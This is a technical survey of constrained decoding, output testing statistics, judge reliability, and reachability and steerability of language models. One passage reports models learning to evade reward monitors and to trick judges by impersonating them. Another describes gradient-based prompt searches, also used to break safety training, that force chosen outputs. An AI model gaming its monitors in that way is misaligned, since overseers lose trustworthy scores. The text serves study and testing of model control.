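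Larger models also make mistakes inside valid records. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, put a JSON schema in the prompt and asked 21 models to fill in records from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, matched the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were correct, and fewer than half of its records were entirely correct. The best model for each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the documents and 23.7% on the meetings.

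The strict scoring counts "United States" as wrong where the reference answer is "American", and also counts correct values as wrong if they are in the wrong order. Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning where they could. The true error rates are therefore probably lower than reported, but a record's validity is still weak evidence that its values are correct.

### How masking changes the answer

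Masking can also change which valid output the model produces. Suppose the field for the cause of the delay allows only "the sender" and "weather". Without masking, the model starts with "the" 90% of the time, usually to write "the van broke down", and continues with "sender" in only 1% of those cases. The other 10% of the time, it writes "weather" and stops.

| Opening | Probability | Continuations that fit the format | Share of valid outputs | Share with masking |
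|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 90% | 1% | 8% | 90% |
| "weather" | 10% | 100% | 92% | 10% |

Without the constraint, the model would write "the sender" 0.9% of the time and "weather" 10% of the time, so "the sender" would make up 0.9 / 10.9, or about 8%, of the valid outputs. But the parser checks only whether an opening can still lead to a valid value, and "the" can. The program therefore still chooses "the" 90% of the time, after which "sender" is the only word allowed. As a result, the sender is blamed in nine out of ten of the company's records, even though the model gave that answer a very low probability.

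Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed this effect in Mixtral, an open model. When they asked it for a string of zeros and ones that ended in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. When they used masking to allow only 00000 or a five-digit binary string starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model often opened with 0, which left 00000 as the only permitted string. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that masking commits the model to an opening even if the most probable texts that begin that way break the required format.

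### Remedies for the distortion

The simplest remedy is to let the model write freely and discard every output that breaks the format. This produces valid outputs in the right proportions, but in the example it takes about nine attempts per record, and for a long document in a strict format it could take millions.

An exact remedy at the level of tokens would multiply each token's probability by c, the chance that the text will end up valid if the model continues freely from there:

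q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ∝ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) × c(x₁, …, xᵢ)

For "the" this gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and for "weather" 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, which are in the right proportion. FUDGE's classifier estimates the same kind of quantity for attributes such as formality. Ordinary masking in effect sets c to 1 for every token the parser allows. Computing c exactly requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is impractical for a real grammar.

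Park and colleagues use the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for the task of sampling valid outputs in the right proportions. Their method, ASAp, learns c from its own attempts. It starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes. After one attempt that produces "the sender", it has recorded that 99% of the probability after "the" led to invalid text, so it lowers c for "the" from 1 to 0.01. One attempt is enough in this tiny example, but *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that with realistic grammars ASAp can take thousands of samples to start converging.

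Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate c in advance with a small model. They have the language model write 1,000 texts without constraints, record the parser's state at each token, and train the small model to predict from that state and the next token whether the finished text will be valid. On grammars for database queries and bit-vector formulas, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than with masking alone, by a standard measure of distance. The method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking, and its distribution was on average further from the correct one.

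Sequential Monte Carlo, which Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, applied to language models, writes several texts in parallel. It resembles the weighted copies that Skreta and colleagues use for images. At each step the program does three things:

1. It extends every unfinished text by one allowed token.
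2. It multiplies the text's weight by Z, the total probability of the tokens that were allowed at that step.
3. If a few texts hold most of the weight, it draws a new set in proportion to the weights, which copies the promising texts and drops the others.

Suppose nine of ten texts open with "the" and one with "weather". At the next step only "sender" is allowed after "the", so those nine texts each fall to a weight of 0.01, or 0.09 in total, while the "weather" text keeps its weight of 1. Texts that open with "the sender" then hold 0.09 / 1.09, or about 8%, of the total weight, which is the correct share.

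*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) reports what each part of this method contributes when it uses ten texts at a time. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote database queries, masking raised accuracy from 53.1% to 55.9%, and correcting the weights raised it to 59.7%. On a task that required stating a planning goal in a formal language, the correction made no significant difference (8.6% without it, 8.3% with it), but adding resampling and a check that simulated the plan raised accuracy to 41.9%. For these tasks, checking the content of unfinished texts improved accuracy much more than correcting the weights did.

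*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask on and rewards it for complete outputs, so that it can learn which openings lead to outputs that are both valid and good.

None of these remedies makes the record true. If the van broke down, the corrected program will record the weather as the cause 92% of the time, which is also wrong. The company needs to add "the van" or "other" to the allowed values.

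### Whether constraints lower accuracy

Several studies have reported that constrained decoding makes models reason worse. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking disallowed tokens can't be the sole cause if the prompt, the required format and the preceding reasoning stay the same. At every step, the program divides the probability of each allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens, which is never more than 1, so the probability of a correct answer that fits the format cannot fall.

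This is compatible with the distortion. In the example, "weather" has a probability of 10% with or without the mask. If the weather did cause the delay, masking leaves the probability of a correct answer unchanged, whereas a proper correction would raise it to 92%. Mixtral's drop from 90% to 30% doesn't contradict the proof either, because the 90% included strings of any length, and the format then ruled out most of them.

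Nguyen and colleagues also tested the claim on open models of up to 32 billion parameters. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding consistently matched or beat unconstrained decoding. In one test, models had to join the last letters of several names, and a second model then extracted the answer from their reasoning. Constraining the extraction raised accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points for six Qwen models.

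Other results look much worse. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints helped weaker models but cut the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes 4 405B, a large open model, from 92.5% to 35.0%. *ExtractBench* also found that accuracy can decline in the providers' structured modes. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most such losses to differences in prompts and formats. That could explain the decline in ExtractBench, which removed the schema from the prompt in structured mode, although Anthropic's mode adds its own system prompt describing the format. A schema can also reduce accuracy by leaving no room to reason before the answer. The proof excludes this case because it holds the reasoning fixed.

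*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that constraints well suited to the programming task help the smaller Gemma 2 2B more than the larger Qwen 2.5 32B.

### What 300 clean runs establish

No parser can guarantee that a letter is formal, so the company has to test. If a model fails at a rate p, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is

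(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system fails 1% of the time, the probability of 300 runs without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n runs without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, which is about 10% for 30 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. A single failure in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%. Cheng and colleagues apply related sampling bounds to whole sets of reachable outputs.

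This is much weaker than a guarantee by construction. Treated only as a statistical test, Chavan's 14 valid outputs out of 14 would put the failure rate below 19%, but the mask gives a stronger reason to expect valid output on a fifteenth task.

A bound of 1% may also be too loose. A company that sends 10,000 letters a month could still be sending up to 100 bad ones.

The runs must use inputs drawn independently from those the company will receive. With greedy decoding, 300 runs of one prompt normally give the same letter every time, so they count as one test. With random sampling, they show how often that prompt fails, but they don't cover other customers' complaints. Three hundred complaints from a quiet month don't establish much about the Christmas rush either, and no random sample covers a customer who deliberately tries to make the model misbehave.

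The overall failure rate can hide high failure rates among small groups of customers. If 2% of complaints are in Welsh, a sample of 300 will contain about six of them. Even if all six runs succeed, the failure rate for Welsh complaints could still be as high as 39%.

The bound also assumes the tester chose the prompt before the test. Suppose a clerk tries 20 different prompts, each with a true failure rate of 1%, runs 300 new tests on each and keeps any prompt that passes all 300. The chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The clerk should test the chosen prompt again on fresh complaints.

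### Scorers make mistakes too

A sample with no detected failures bounds only the rate of failures that the scorer detects. If the scorer misses half of all failures at random, 300 clean results put the true failure rate below 2% rather than 1%.

Language models are now usually used as judges to score qualities such as formality. The AxBench judge's ratings matched human ratings only moderately, while those of the judge Bhalla and colleagues used for coherence matched more closely. A judge that rates coherence well still needs to be tested on formality.

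In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 choose the better of two chatbot replies. Leaving out ties, it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. But when the researchers swapped the order of the replies, GPT-4's verdicts were consistent in only about 65% of cases. They also found that model judges could prefer longer replies that added nothing, and saw signs that some favoured their own writing. These models are now old, so the percentages are out of date, but swapping the order is still an easy way to test any judge that compares two texts.

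A scorer is least trustworthy when the control method has already used it. Suppose a model writes 100 letters, of which 20 are formal and 80 are casual. A classifier passes all 20 formal letters and wrongly passes eight casual ones. If the control method keeps only these 28 letters, the same classifier will score them as 100% formal, but the true figure is 71%. A second classifier with the same error rate that makes its errors independently would pass about 21 of the 28, or 75%. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled examples may make the same mistakes, in which case the second would add little.

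Gradient guidance can inflate the score further, because it moves the output in whatever direction raises the score, even if that means exploiting the classifier's errors. Training on the score changes the model itself in the same way. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They cite models that learned to trick judges by impersonating them.

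Control can also increase the share of a scorer's alarms that are false. Welbl and colleagues found that human raters often disagreed with high toxicity scores on text from strongly detoxified models. This can happen simply because toxic texts become rare. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 200 of 1,000 texts are toxic, it flags 180 toxic texts and 16 harmless ones, so 8% of its alarms are false. If detoxification leaves only ten toxic texts among the 1,000, it flags nine of them and about 20 harmless ones, so more than two thirds of its alarms are false.

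A company can correct for such errors if people label a sample of the controlled outputs. Let t be the share of formal letters that the judge passes, f the share of casual letters that it passes, and s the share of all letters that it passes. The true share of formal letters is then

r = (s − f) / (t − f)

If the judge passes 80% of all letters, 95% of the formal ones and 40% of the casual ones, r is 0.40 / 0.55, or 73%. This figure depends on who labelled the letters, because other people might draw the line between formal and casual elsewhere. The correction becomes unstable when t and f are close, because the judge then barely distinguishes formal letters from casual ones.

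### Tests that measure a different output

A test with a good sample and an accurate scorer can still measure the wrong thing. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by steering models, and found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. They also found no single steering intervention that worked across a whole model family without breaking the model.

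A multiple-choice answer can depend on a single token, so it can remain correct even when steering has damaged the model enough to ruin a long letter. A company that steers a model to write letters should therefore test it by having it write letters.

Asking a model about itself can mislead even more. Kocielnik and colleagues, whose separate directions for self-description and behaviour were described earlier, compared nine ways of building a steering vector for risk-taking in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with two games, in which the model chose how many cards to turn over or how far to inflate a balloon before risking a loss. They measured self-description with two questionnaires, on personality and willingness to take risks. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

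| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or personality | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Vectors built from instructions seemed to control both. But when Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of these vectors that carried surface cues, mostly about choosing larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. Much of the apparent risk-taking was a preference for larger quantities, which in these games means choosing more cards and more air.

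Kocielnik and colleagues could also deliberately make a model's words and actions disagree. According to their project page, combining a vector that shifted behaviour with one that shifted self-description moved both towards more risk or both towards less in 91% of cases. When they reversed the second vector, the model described itself as more cautious while playing more recklessly, or the other way round, in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A model's answers could therefore match its behaviour today but stop matching after a change to its internals.

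The behavioural tests also have limits. Vectors built from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other, so a single game is a poor measure of general risk-taking. Both games are text exercises scored from the probabilities of possible answers, and a model might act differently when it pays out real compensation claims. The company should therefore test the model's caution with claims by giving it claims to decide.

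### What a user can check from outside

The clerk can't see token probabilities or activations, but most of these checks need only the model's outputs. An ordinary program can validate the record against its schema, count the sentences in the letter and compare the parcel number with the company's database. The database comparison can catch some errors that constrained decoding misses, such as a parcel number that is well-formed but wrong.

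The program should also read the stop reason that comes with each reply, which Anthropic uses to mark refusals and replies cut off at the token limit. A refusal still arrives with the usual success code, so a program that checks only that code could file it as a normal record.

A user can detect the distortion from masking. The clerk can ask for the cause of the same delay 100 times in free text and 100 times with the schema. If the sender is the stated cause in one free-text answer and 90 schema answers, the format is changing the answer. The comparison is fairest if the wording of the request stays the same and the free-text prompt also lists the allowed values.

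To check formality, the clerk can mix letters written with and without the instruction, hide which is which, and ask a colleague to rate them. If the colleague can't tell the two groups apart, the instruction has no noticeable effect, even if a judge model scores them differently. The clerk should keep the complaints used for this test and repeat it whenever the provider changes the model, because the earlier results apply only to the old model.

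## Measuring which outputs can be reached

A company that tests one prompt on 300 complaints learns how often that prompt works. If the prompt fails, a better one may exist, or the model may be unable to produce such a letter at all. To find out which is true, some researchers have turned to control theory, the branch of engineering used to keep aircraft, power grids and chemical plants within set limits.

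### A dialogue as a system

Control theory describes a system by its state, the inputs that can change the state, and the outputs that somebody measures. Cheng and colleagues apply this description to a dialogue and count time in turns. After t turns,

xₜ = φ(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; u₀, …, uₜ₋₁)

yₜ = h(xₜ)

Here x₀ is the text that opens the conversation, the u's are the user's messages, φ is the model together with its sampling method, xₜ is the model's latest reply, and h is the scorer. Suppose the clerk's chat opens with banter about football (x₀). The clerk asks for a formal apology (u₀), the model writes one (x₁), and the scorer rates its formality 0.6 (y₁). The clerk then asks for a more formal one (u₁), and the next letter scores 0.8 (y₂).

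Amo Alonso and Pavone consider a dialogue harder to control than the model's activations, because nobody has a usable equation for φ and the clerk sees only the replies.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys both how control theory is applied to language models and how language models are used in control, including to help design controllers.

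### Whether prompts can lead a chatbot anywhere

In early 2023, users steered a popular chatbot into replies that readers found disturbing. *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) asks whether a person with the right prompts could steer a bot to any reply. The paper considers only "meaningful" sentences, defined as those that someone could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. Without this limit the question would not be very interesting, because with enough randomness a model can produce any string of tokens, and almost all such strings are gibberish.

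They also distinguished reachability from controllability. A model can reach a sentence if it produces that sentence with a probability above some threshold, which may be tiny. It is controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model almost certain to produce it. A model that writes a particular apology once in a million attempts can reach that apology if the threshold is low enough, but it is not controllable.

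The proofs assume a dialogue in which the bot and the user take turns adding a single token. One theorem shows that controlling the last few tokens requires that, whatever the most recent tokens are, changing the earlier ones can produce every possible next token. The other theorem gives a much stricter condition that is sufficient for control. With everything else fixed, each choice of the token at one particular position must lead to a different next token. Real models probably rarely meet it, since swapping one word in a long letter usually leaves the most probable next word unchanged.

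Soatto and colleagues' claim that actual chatbots are controllable rests on the postulate that, for a well-trained model, each meaning has a prompt that leads to it with high probability. This comes close to assuming the conclusion. In their experiments, they tested how models represent meaning, not whether prompts can control them. If the postulate holds, a skilled adversary could steer an unprotected bot to any meaning. Soatto and colleagues argue that designers can add safeguards that redirect a conversation before it reaches forbidden meanings, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles.

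### Forcing the next token

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, objected that a theory restricted to meaningful sentences is hard to apply in practice. They allowed any string of tokens as a prompt and measured what such prompts could do. They fixed a piece of text x₀, placed a prompt of at most k tokens before it, and defined the reachable set Rᵏ(x₀) as all the outputs that some such prompt can produce. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of examples if

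P(y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀)) ≤ ε

for a randomly chosen pair of text x₀ and target output y. If 3% of the targets are out of reach of every ten-token prompt, for example, then k is 10 and ε is 0.03.

Their theorem concerns a single attention layer, the part of a model that mixes information between tokens. The layer's output at each position is a sum of contributions from the fixed text and from the prompt. To produce a wanted output, the prompt has to cancel whatever part of the fixed text's contribution points in a different direction. No prompt of k tokens can do so if, at any position i,

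‖Y⊥ᵢ‖ > k × γᵢ

where Y⊥ᵢ is the part at right angles to the wanted output, computed from the fixed text alone, and γᵢ limits how much each prompt token can contribute. If that part has length 5 and γᵢ is 0.8, six prompt tokens can't cancel it, because 6 × 0.8 is only 4.8. At seven tokens the theorem no longer rules the output out, though it doesn't guarantee success either. The theorem doesn't extend to a whole model with many layers.

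Bhargava and colleagues tested three open models from 2023, Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B, with greedy decoding. They took extracts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and tried to force one particular next token. Their program first built prompts of one to three tokens. If these failed, it tried prompts of up to ten tokens, using a search method that chooses which tokens to swap based on gradients. Other researchers had used this method to find prompts that break chatbots' safety training.

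A prompt of ten tokens or fewer was enough to make the model produce the article's actual next word more than 97% of the time. For the 75 tokens that the model considered likeliest, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time. Those 75 are easy targets and a small fraction of the 65,536 tokens in Falcon's vocabulary. When Bhargava and colleagues drew targets evenly from the whole vocabulary, the search succeeded for 46% of them on Falcon 7B. When it succeeded, unlikely tokens needed hardly any more prompt tokens than likely ones. In some cases, four prompt tokens or fewer turned one of the least likely tokens into the most likely.

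These percentages are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that works. They also cover only one token. A prompt that forces "regret" as the next word doesn't determine the rest of the letter. The clerk would also never think to type the strings these searches find.

### Reachable sets with a tolerance

GenCtrl, the framework that Cheng and colleagues built, starts from the inputs people might plausibly use and measures an attribute of the whole reply. The reachable set from a starting point x₀ contains each attribute value that some sequence of permitted inputs produces after t turns:

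R(x₀, U, t) = {y : some u₀, …, uₜ₋₁ in U give yₜ = y}

where U is the set of permitted inputs. For a continuous attribute such as formality, this definition is too strict. With greedy decoding, 11 different requests produce at most 11 letters, and so at most 11 of the infinitely many values between 0 and 1. GenCtrl therefore also counts a value as reachable if some output comes within a tolerance γ of it. With γ = 0.1, a letter that scores 0.62 covers all values from 0.52 to 0.72.

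To estimate the reachable set, a program divides the scale into N bins of width γ (here, N = 10). It then draws inputs at random, runs the dialogue, and records the scores. Random draws will miss very rare outcomes, so the guarantee covers only bins that a sampled dialogue hits with probability at least p. At p = 0.05, it covers a level of formality that appears in one dialogue in ten, but not one that appears in one in a hundred.

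### How many dialogues to sample

The first theorem gives the number of samples m needed for one starting point:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ_R / N) / log(1 − p))

where δ_R is the accepted chance of missing any bin that should count. As in the bound for 300 clean runs, m samples all miss a given bin with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N × (1 − p)ᵐ, and the formula makes this no larger than δ_R.

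For ten bins, p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.05, the bound requires 104 samples. Cheng and colleagues checked this on Gemma3-4B by treating 10,000 replies as the ground truth and repeating the estimate 200 times. The guarantee held with 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough, so the bound required about 2.5 times as many samples as necessary in this case.

Lowering p requires many more samples. GenCtrl gives 2,204 as the number needed in its worked example for toxicity, which uses eight bins and p = 0.001. The formula actually gives 5,073, and the printed figure seems to come from mixing two kinds of logarithm.

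### From one starting point to nearly all

A controllable value must be reachable from most openings. GenCtrl doesn't require all of them, because a single hostile or bizarre opening could make almost any value unreachable. The α-controllable set contains the bins that can be reached from at least a share 1 − α of openings. With α = 0.1, a level of formality belongs to the set if it can be reached from at least 90% of openings.

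To estimate this set, the program draws k starting points at random, estimates the reachable set of each, and keeps only the bins that appear in all of them. The second theorem sets the number of starting points:

k ≥ log(ε × δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here ε is the accepted error in the final set, where error means bins that are included even though too few starting points reach them. δ_C is the accepted chance that the error exceeds ε because of an unlucky choice of starting points. With ε = δ_C = 0.05 and α = 0.1, k is 57.

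If fewer than 90% of starting points can reach a bin, the probability that the bin appears in all 57 sets is below 0.9⁵⁷, or about 0.0025. The expected error is therefore below 0.0025. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the error exceeds 0.05 is then below 0.0025 / 0.05 = 0.05.

The calculation assumes that all 57 reachable sets are right, so the overall confidence is

(1 − δ_C) × (1 − δ_R)ᵏ

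and small risks for each set add up quickly:

| Chance of error per reachable set (δ_R) | Samples per starting point | Total samples | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.0005 | 194 | 11,058 | 92% |

If each set has a 5% risk of being wrong, the chance that all 57 are right is only 0.95⁵⁷, or about 5%. Cutting that risk a hundredfold less than doubles the work, because δ_R enters the first formula through a logarithm. GenCtrl's software searches for the division of risk between δ_R and δ_C that requires the least work. By these formulas, about 12,400 samples are enough for 95% confidence.

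### Why a missing value proves less

Cheng and colleagues state that their estimate can include too many values but never too few. This is true for the set of values that every starting point can reach, but not for the α-controllable set as they define it. Their definition allows some exceptions, while the estimate drops a bin if even one sampled starting point fails to reach it. If 95% of starting points can reach a level of formality, that level belongs to the set at α = 0.1, but there is only about a 5% chance that all 57 sampled starting points can reach it.

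An example in Cheng and colleagues' own paper shows the same problem. It has four starting points and four sentence lengths, and each length can be reached from exactly three of the starting points. At α = 0.25, all four lengths are in the controllable set by definition. But each length is missing from one of the four reachable sets, so the intersection of those sets is empty.

Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a different rule that keeps each bin reached from at least a share 1 − α of the sampled starting points. This fits the definition better, but a bin reached from 89% of starting points would then often pass by chance, and the proof based on 0.9⁵⁷ doesn't cover this rule. Under the published procedure, a finding that a model is controllable over some range is therefore fairly strong evidence, but a negative finding may come from a few awkward starting points.

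### Formality in small language models

Cheng and colleagues' main experiment closely resembles the clerk's task. A program prompted three small models, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, for a story with a formality drawn at random between 0% and 100%. A neural network scored each reply. If the score was off, the program sent feedback that the answer was too formal or too informal, along with the requested and obtained percentages. The dialogue lasted up to five turns and started from a conversation opening written by another model, Mistral 7B.

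Without examples in the prompt, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all leaned towards formal text. Gemma3-4B's controllable set covered barely half of the formality scale. When the first request included five example sentences with their formality percentages, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. Examples helped these two models more than feedback did, since their first replies with examples covered more of the scale than their fifth replies without them. For SmolLM3-3B, feedback helped more than examples.

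In the transcripts, Qwen3-4B tended to pick the example nearest to the requested percentage and vary it. For a request of 25.65%, it started from the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", and wrote "wow i'm so tired of this weather", which scored 12.27%. After one correction it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today" and scored 25.24%.

When the requested formality was 96.31%, feedback hardly helped. The model wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", was told this was too formal, and changed "at once" to "immediately" and then to "without delay". The scores stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. These replies still count as successes in the estimate of the controllable set because they lie within the tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points). The request also asked for a story, which these sentences hardly are, but the scorer measured only formality.

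Feedback also made models overshoot. Their replies often jumped past the target instead of approaching it gradually, even though the models had both the target and their last score.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of size on Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples. Larger models covered more of the formality scale, which runs from 0 to 1, and this improvement continued up to 14 billion parameters. The match between request and result improved mostly among the smallest models and then levelled off. Even the 14B model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average. A model that ignored the request would miss by 0.33 on average if it returned a random level of formality, and by 0.25 if it always returned 0.5. The 14B model's scores rose with the requested formality, but its average error was no smaller than if it had always written at 0.5.

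Qwen3-4B did much better with five examples, reaching a median error of 0.09. The examples seem to have mattered more than additional parameters, although the two tests are not a direct comparison.

### Uneven results on simple tasks

The same models also had to produce an odd or even number, a string of one to ten characters, and a sentence with a given average word length. A model's success on one task did not reliably predict its success on another. With five examples, Gemma3-4B did best on word length. Its controllable set covered 61% of the range from 2 to 10 letters, compared with 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. But Gemma3-4B was not fully controllable on odd and even numbers, which Qwen3-4B handled perfectly. When Qwen3-4B could not meet a request for long words, it often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat".

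SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number but still wasn't controllable on that task. An average can hide this sort of failure. Suppose a model obeys every request from 80 of 100 openings but always answers with an even number from the other 20. If half the requests from each opening are for odd numbers, the model is right 90% of the time, even though it can't reach an odd number from a fifth of the openings.

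Most of these tests used greedy decoding. When Cheng and colleagues let the models sample at random, the outputs spread out more and followed the requests less closely, but the broad pattern stayed the same.

### Images that cover the whole range but ignore the request

The program prompted image models for 0 to 20 objects of one kind on a white background, across 80 kinds of object, and an object detector counted the objects in each image. The best model, FLUX-s, usually drew more objects when prompted for more, with a median correlation above 0.9 between the requested and counted numbers, but its median error was still 3.52 objects. Some of this error may come from the detector, which has to count up to 20 objects that can overlap.

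Position was harder to control. The prompt asked for an object in one of the four corners or in the centre, and the models tended to put it in the centre. FLUX-s reached all five positions across the 80 kinds of object, but it often put the object in a different position from the one requested.

The gap between reachability and calibration was widest for colour saturation. FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, produced images across the whole range of saturation, so their controllable sets covered that range. But the correlation between requested and measured saturation was below 0.1. GenCtrl calls saturation "not controllable" in its main text but calls these two models "theoretically controllable" in its appendix.

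Both descriptions are defensible, because the method records only which values appear, not whether the right request produced them. A model that ignored every prompt and varied saturation at random could get full coverage, so Cheng and colleagues also report correlation and average error. A model that covers half the range and follows requests within it could be more useful to a user than one that covers the whole range by accident.

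### What the guarantees cover

Cheng and colleagues state that a guarantee holds only for the chosen inputs, scorer and starting points. The choice of inputs can matter a lot, since adding five examples raised Gemma3-4B's coverage from about half of the formality scale to all of it. The starting points in that experiment were also fairly easy, because the openings were unrelated to formality. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models need longer conversations when the opening conflicts with the task, so a customer's furious complaint in capitals could give a different result from a neutral greeting.

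The theorems are distribution-free, so the required number of samples is the same whatever inputs the tester draws from, but the resulting set still depends on those inputs. Amo Alonso and Pavone blur this distinction when they write that such a certificate "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution". They also call the part of the scale that Gemma3-4B missed without examples "provably-not-reachable" and say that no permitted sequence of inputs could push the model there. But in GenCtrl, which Amo Alonso also worked on, the researchers checked by hand that some input could reach the formality values they requested, including 0 and 1. The sampled dialogues showed only that requests and corrections of that kind rarely or never reached those values.

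GenCtrl's use of random prompts matters most when someone uses it to show that a harmful output is out of reach. If one prompt in a million produces that output, a sample of 194 random prompts has about a 0.02% chance of including such a prompt. An attacker could search for the best prompt with a method like that of Bhargava and colleagues. GenCtrl measures what typical prompts do, so the two methods can produce very different results for the same model and both be correct. Neither measures what people with a goal get in practice, because those people don't choose prompts at random or run a gradient search.

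Amo Alonso and Pavone suggest that regulators could use such certificates alongside benchmarks, which developers can overfit. A developer who chose the inputs and starting points could also make a certificate easy to obtain, so a regulator would have to set both.

Measuring several attributes together quickly increases the number of samples needed. Ten levels each of formality, length and warmth make 1,000 combinations. For all of them to count as reachable, p can be at most 0.001, and the first theorem then requires about 9,900 samples for each starting point at δ_R = 0.05. Real attributes are often related, so fewer combinations can occur. Cheng and colleagues recommend coarser bins where possible, such as safe and unsafe.

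The method also doesn't explain why a failure occurs. It can show that the sampled requests don't produce informal letters, but not whether the model lacks the ability, misreads percentages or has learned to avoid casual language. The program keeps every sampled dialogue, so a tester can at least see which requests produced which scores.

### Larger models

The largest language model in these experiments has 14 billion parameters. The Decoder's *Apple study reveals AI controllability is fragile and varies wildly by task* notes that this leaves out widely used frontier models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. When Amo Alonso and Pavone returned to the subject in November 2026, their example was still the formality test on Gemma3-4B.

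The upward trend among the Qwen models suggests that larger models would cover more of the scale. It is weaker evidence about calibration, which had largely stopped improving on formality by 14 billion parameters. Frontier models also differ from small ones in their training, so extending either trend to them would be a guess. GPT-5.5's high scores on the LIFT benchmark show that it follows many explicit instructions well, but the benchmark didn't test intermediate levels of an attribute or vary how a conversation began.

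Such a test is possible because the method needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The example with 57 starting points would take about 11,000 dialogues, or 55,000 replies if each dialogue lasted five turns. The published software loads models that run on the tester's own machines, so someone testing a commercial service might have to write code to connect to it. Amo Alonso and Pavone name two further steps: certifying several related attributes together, and using the estimated sets to choose the next input instead of only checking the model afterwards.

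## Studies of people steering models towards a goal

Vafa and colleagues built a test of steerability, which is how well people with a goal can guide a model to the best output it can produce. The test is based on the process in which someone with a particular picture or letter in mind types a request, looks at the result and tries again.

### Two reasons for a disappointing picture

Suppose the clerk wants a picture of an apology card leaning against a parcel, and would give a perfect one 10 points. The image model always garbles the lettering on the card, so its best possible picture is worth 8. The clerk's prompts produce a picture worth 5. Of the 5 missing points, 2 come from the model's limits and 3 from the difficulty of steering it. In symbols,

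r*(X) − r(h) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(h)]

where r is the clerk's score for a picture, h is the picture the clerk ends up with, r*(X) is the highest score of any possible picture, and r*(S) is the highest score of any picture the model can produce. Vafa and colleagues call the first bracket the producibility gap and the second the steerability gap.

If a new version of the model fixes the lettering, its best picture may be worth 10. If the clerk still gets a 5, the producibility gap has closed, but the steerability gap has grown from 3 to 5 and the clerk is no better off. A developer who checked just the Fréchet distance or the Inception score would see only progress, because both measure what a model can produce.

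It would also be a mistake to judge a model only by its steerability gap, since a model that can produce only one picture has no gap. Vafa and colleagues tested a less extreme case by limiting Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo to between one and three random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. With fewer seeds, people got closer to their goals, but the model could match other generators' pictures less well.

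### Copying a picture the model has already made

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing how the user scores every picture the model could make. Vafa and colleagues avoid this by setting the goal themselves. They show a participant a picture sampled from a model and ask the participant to get the same model to reproduce it. The model has already made the picture, so the producibility gap is zero, and any difference between the copy and the original counts as the steerability gap.

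The main study covered ten image models, including DALL-E 2 and 3, four versions of Stable Diffusion and two of Flux. The researchers generated 554 goal images from captions in a public dataset. The 277 participants had five attempts to copy each goal image they were given, and saw every result before revising their prompt. Other people then rated the 2,770 copies.

The raters said they would have been dissatisfied with 60% of the copies if they had been aiming for the original. They would have been very dissatisfied with 27% and very satisfied with only 10%. Photon Flash did best and DALL-E 2 worst, but the differences between models were small, and larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

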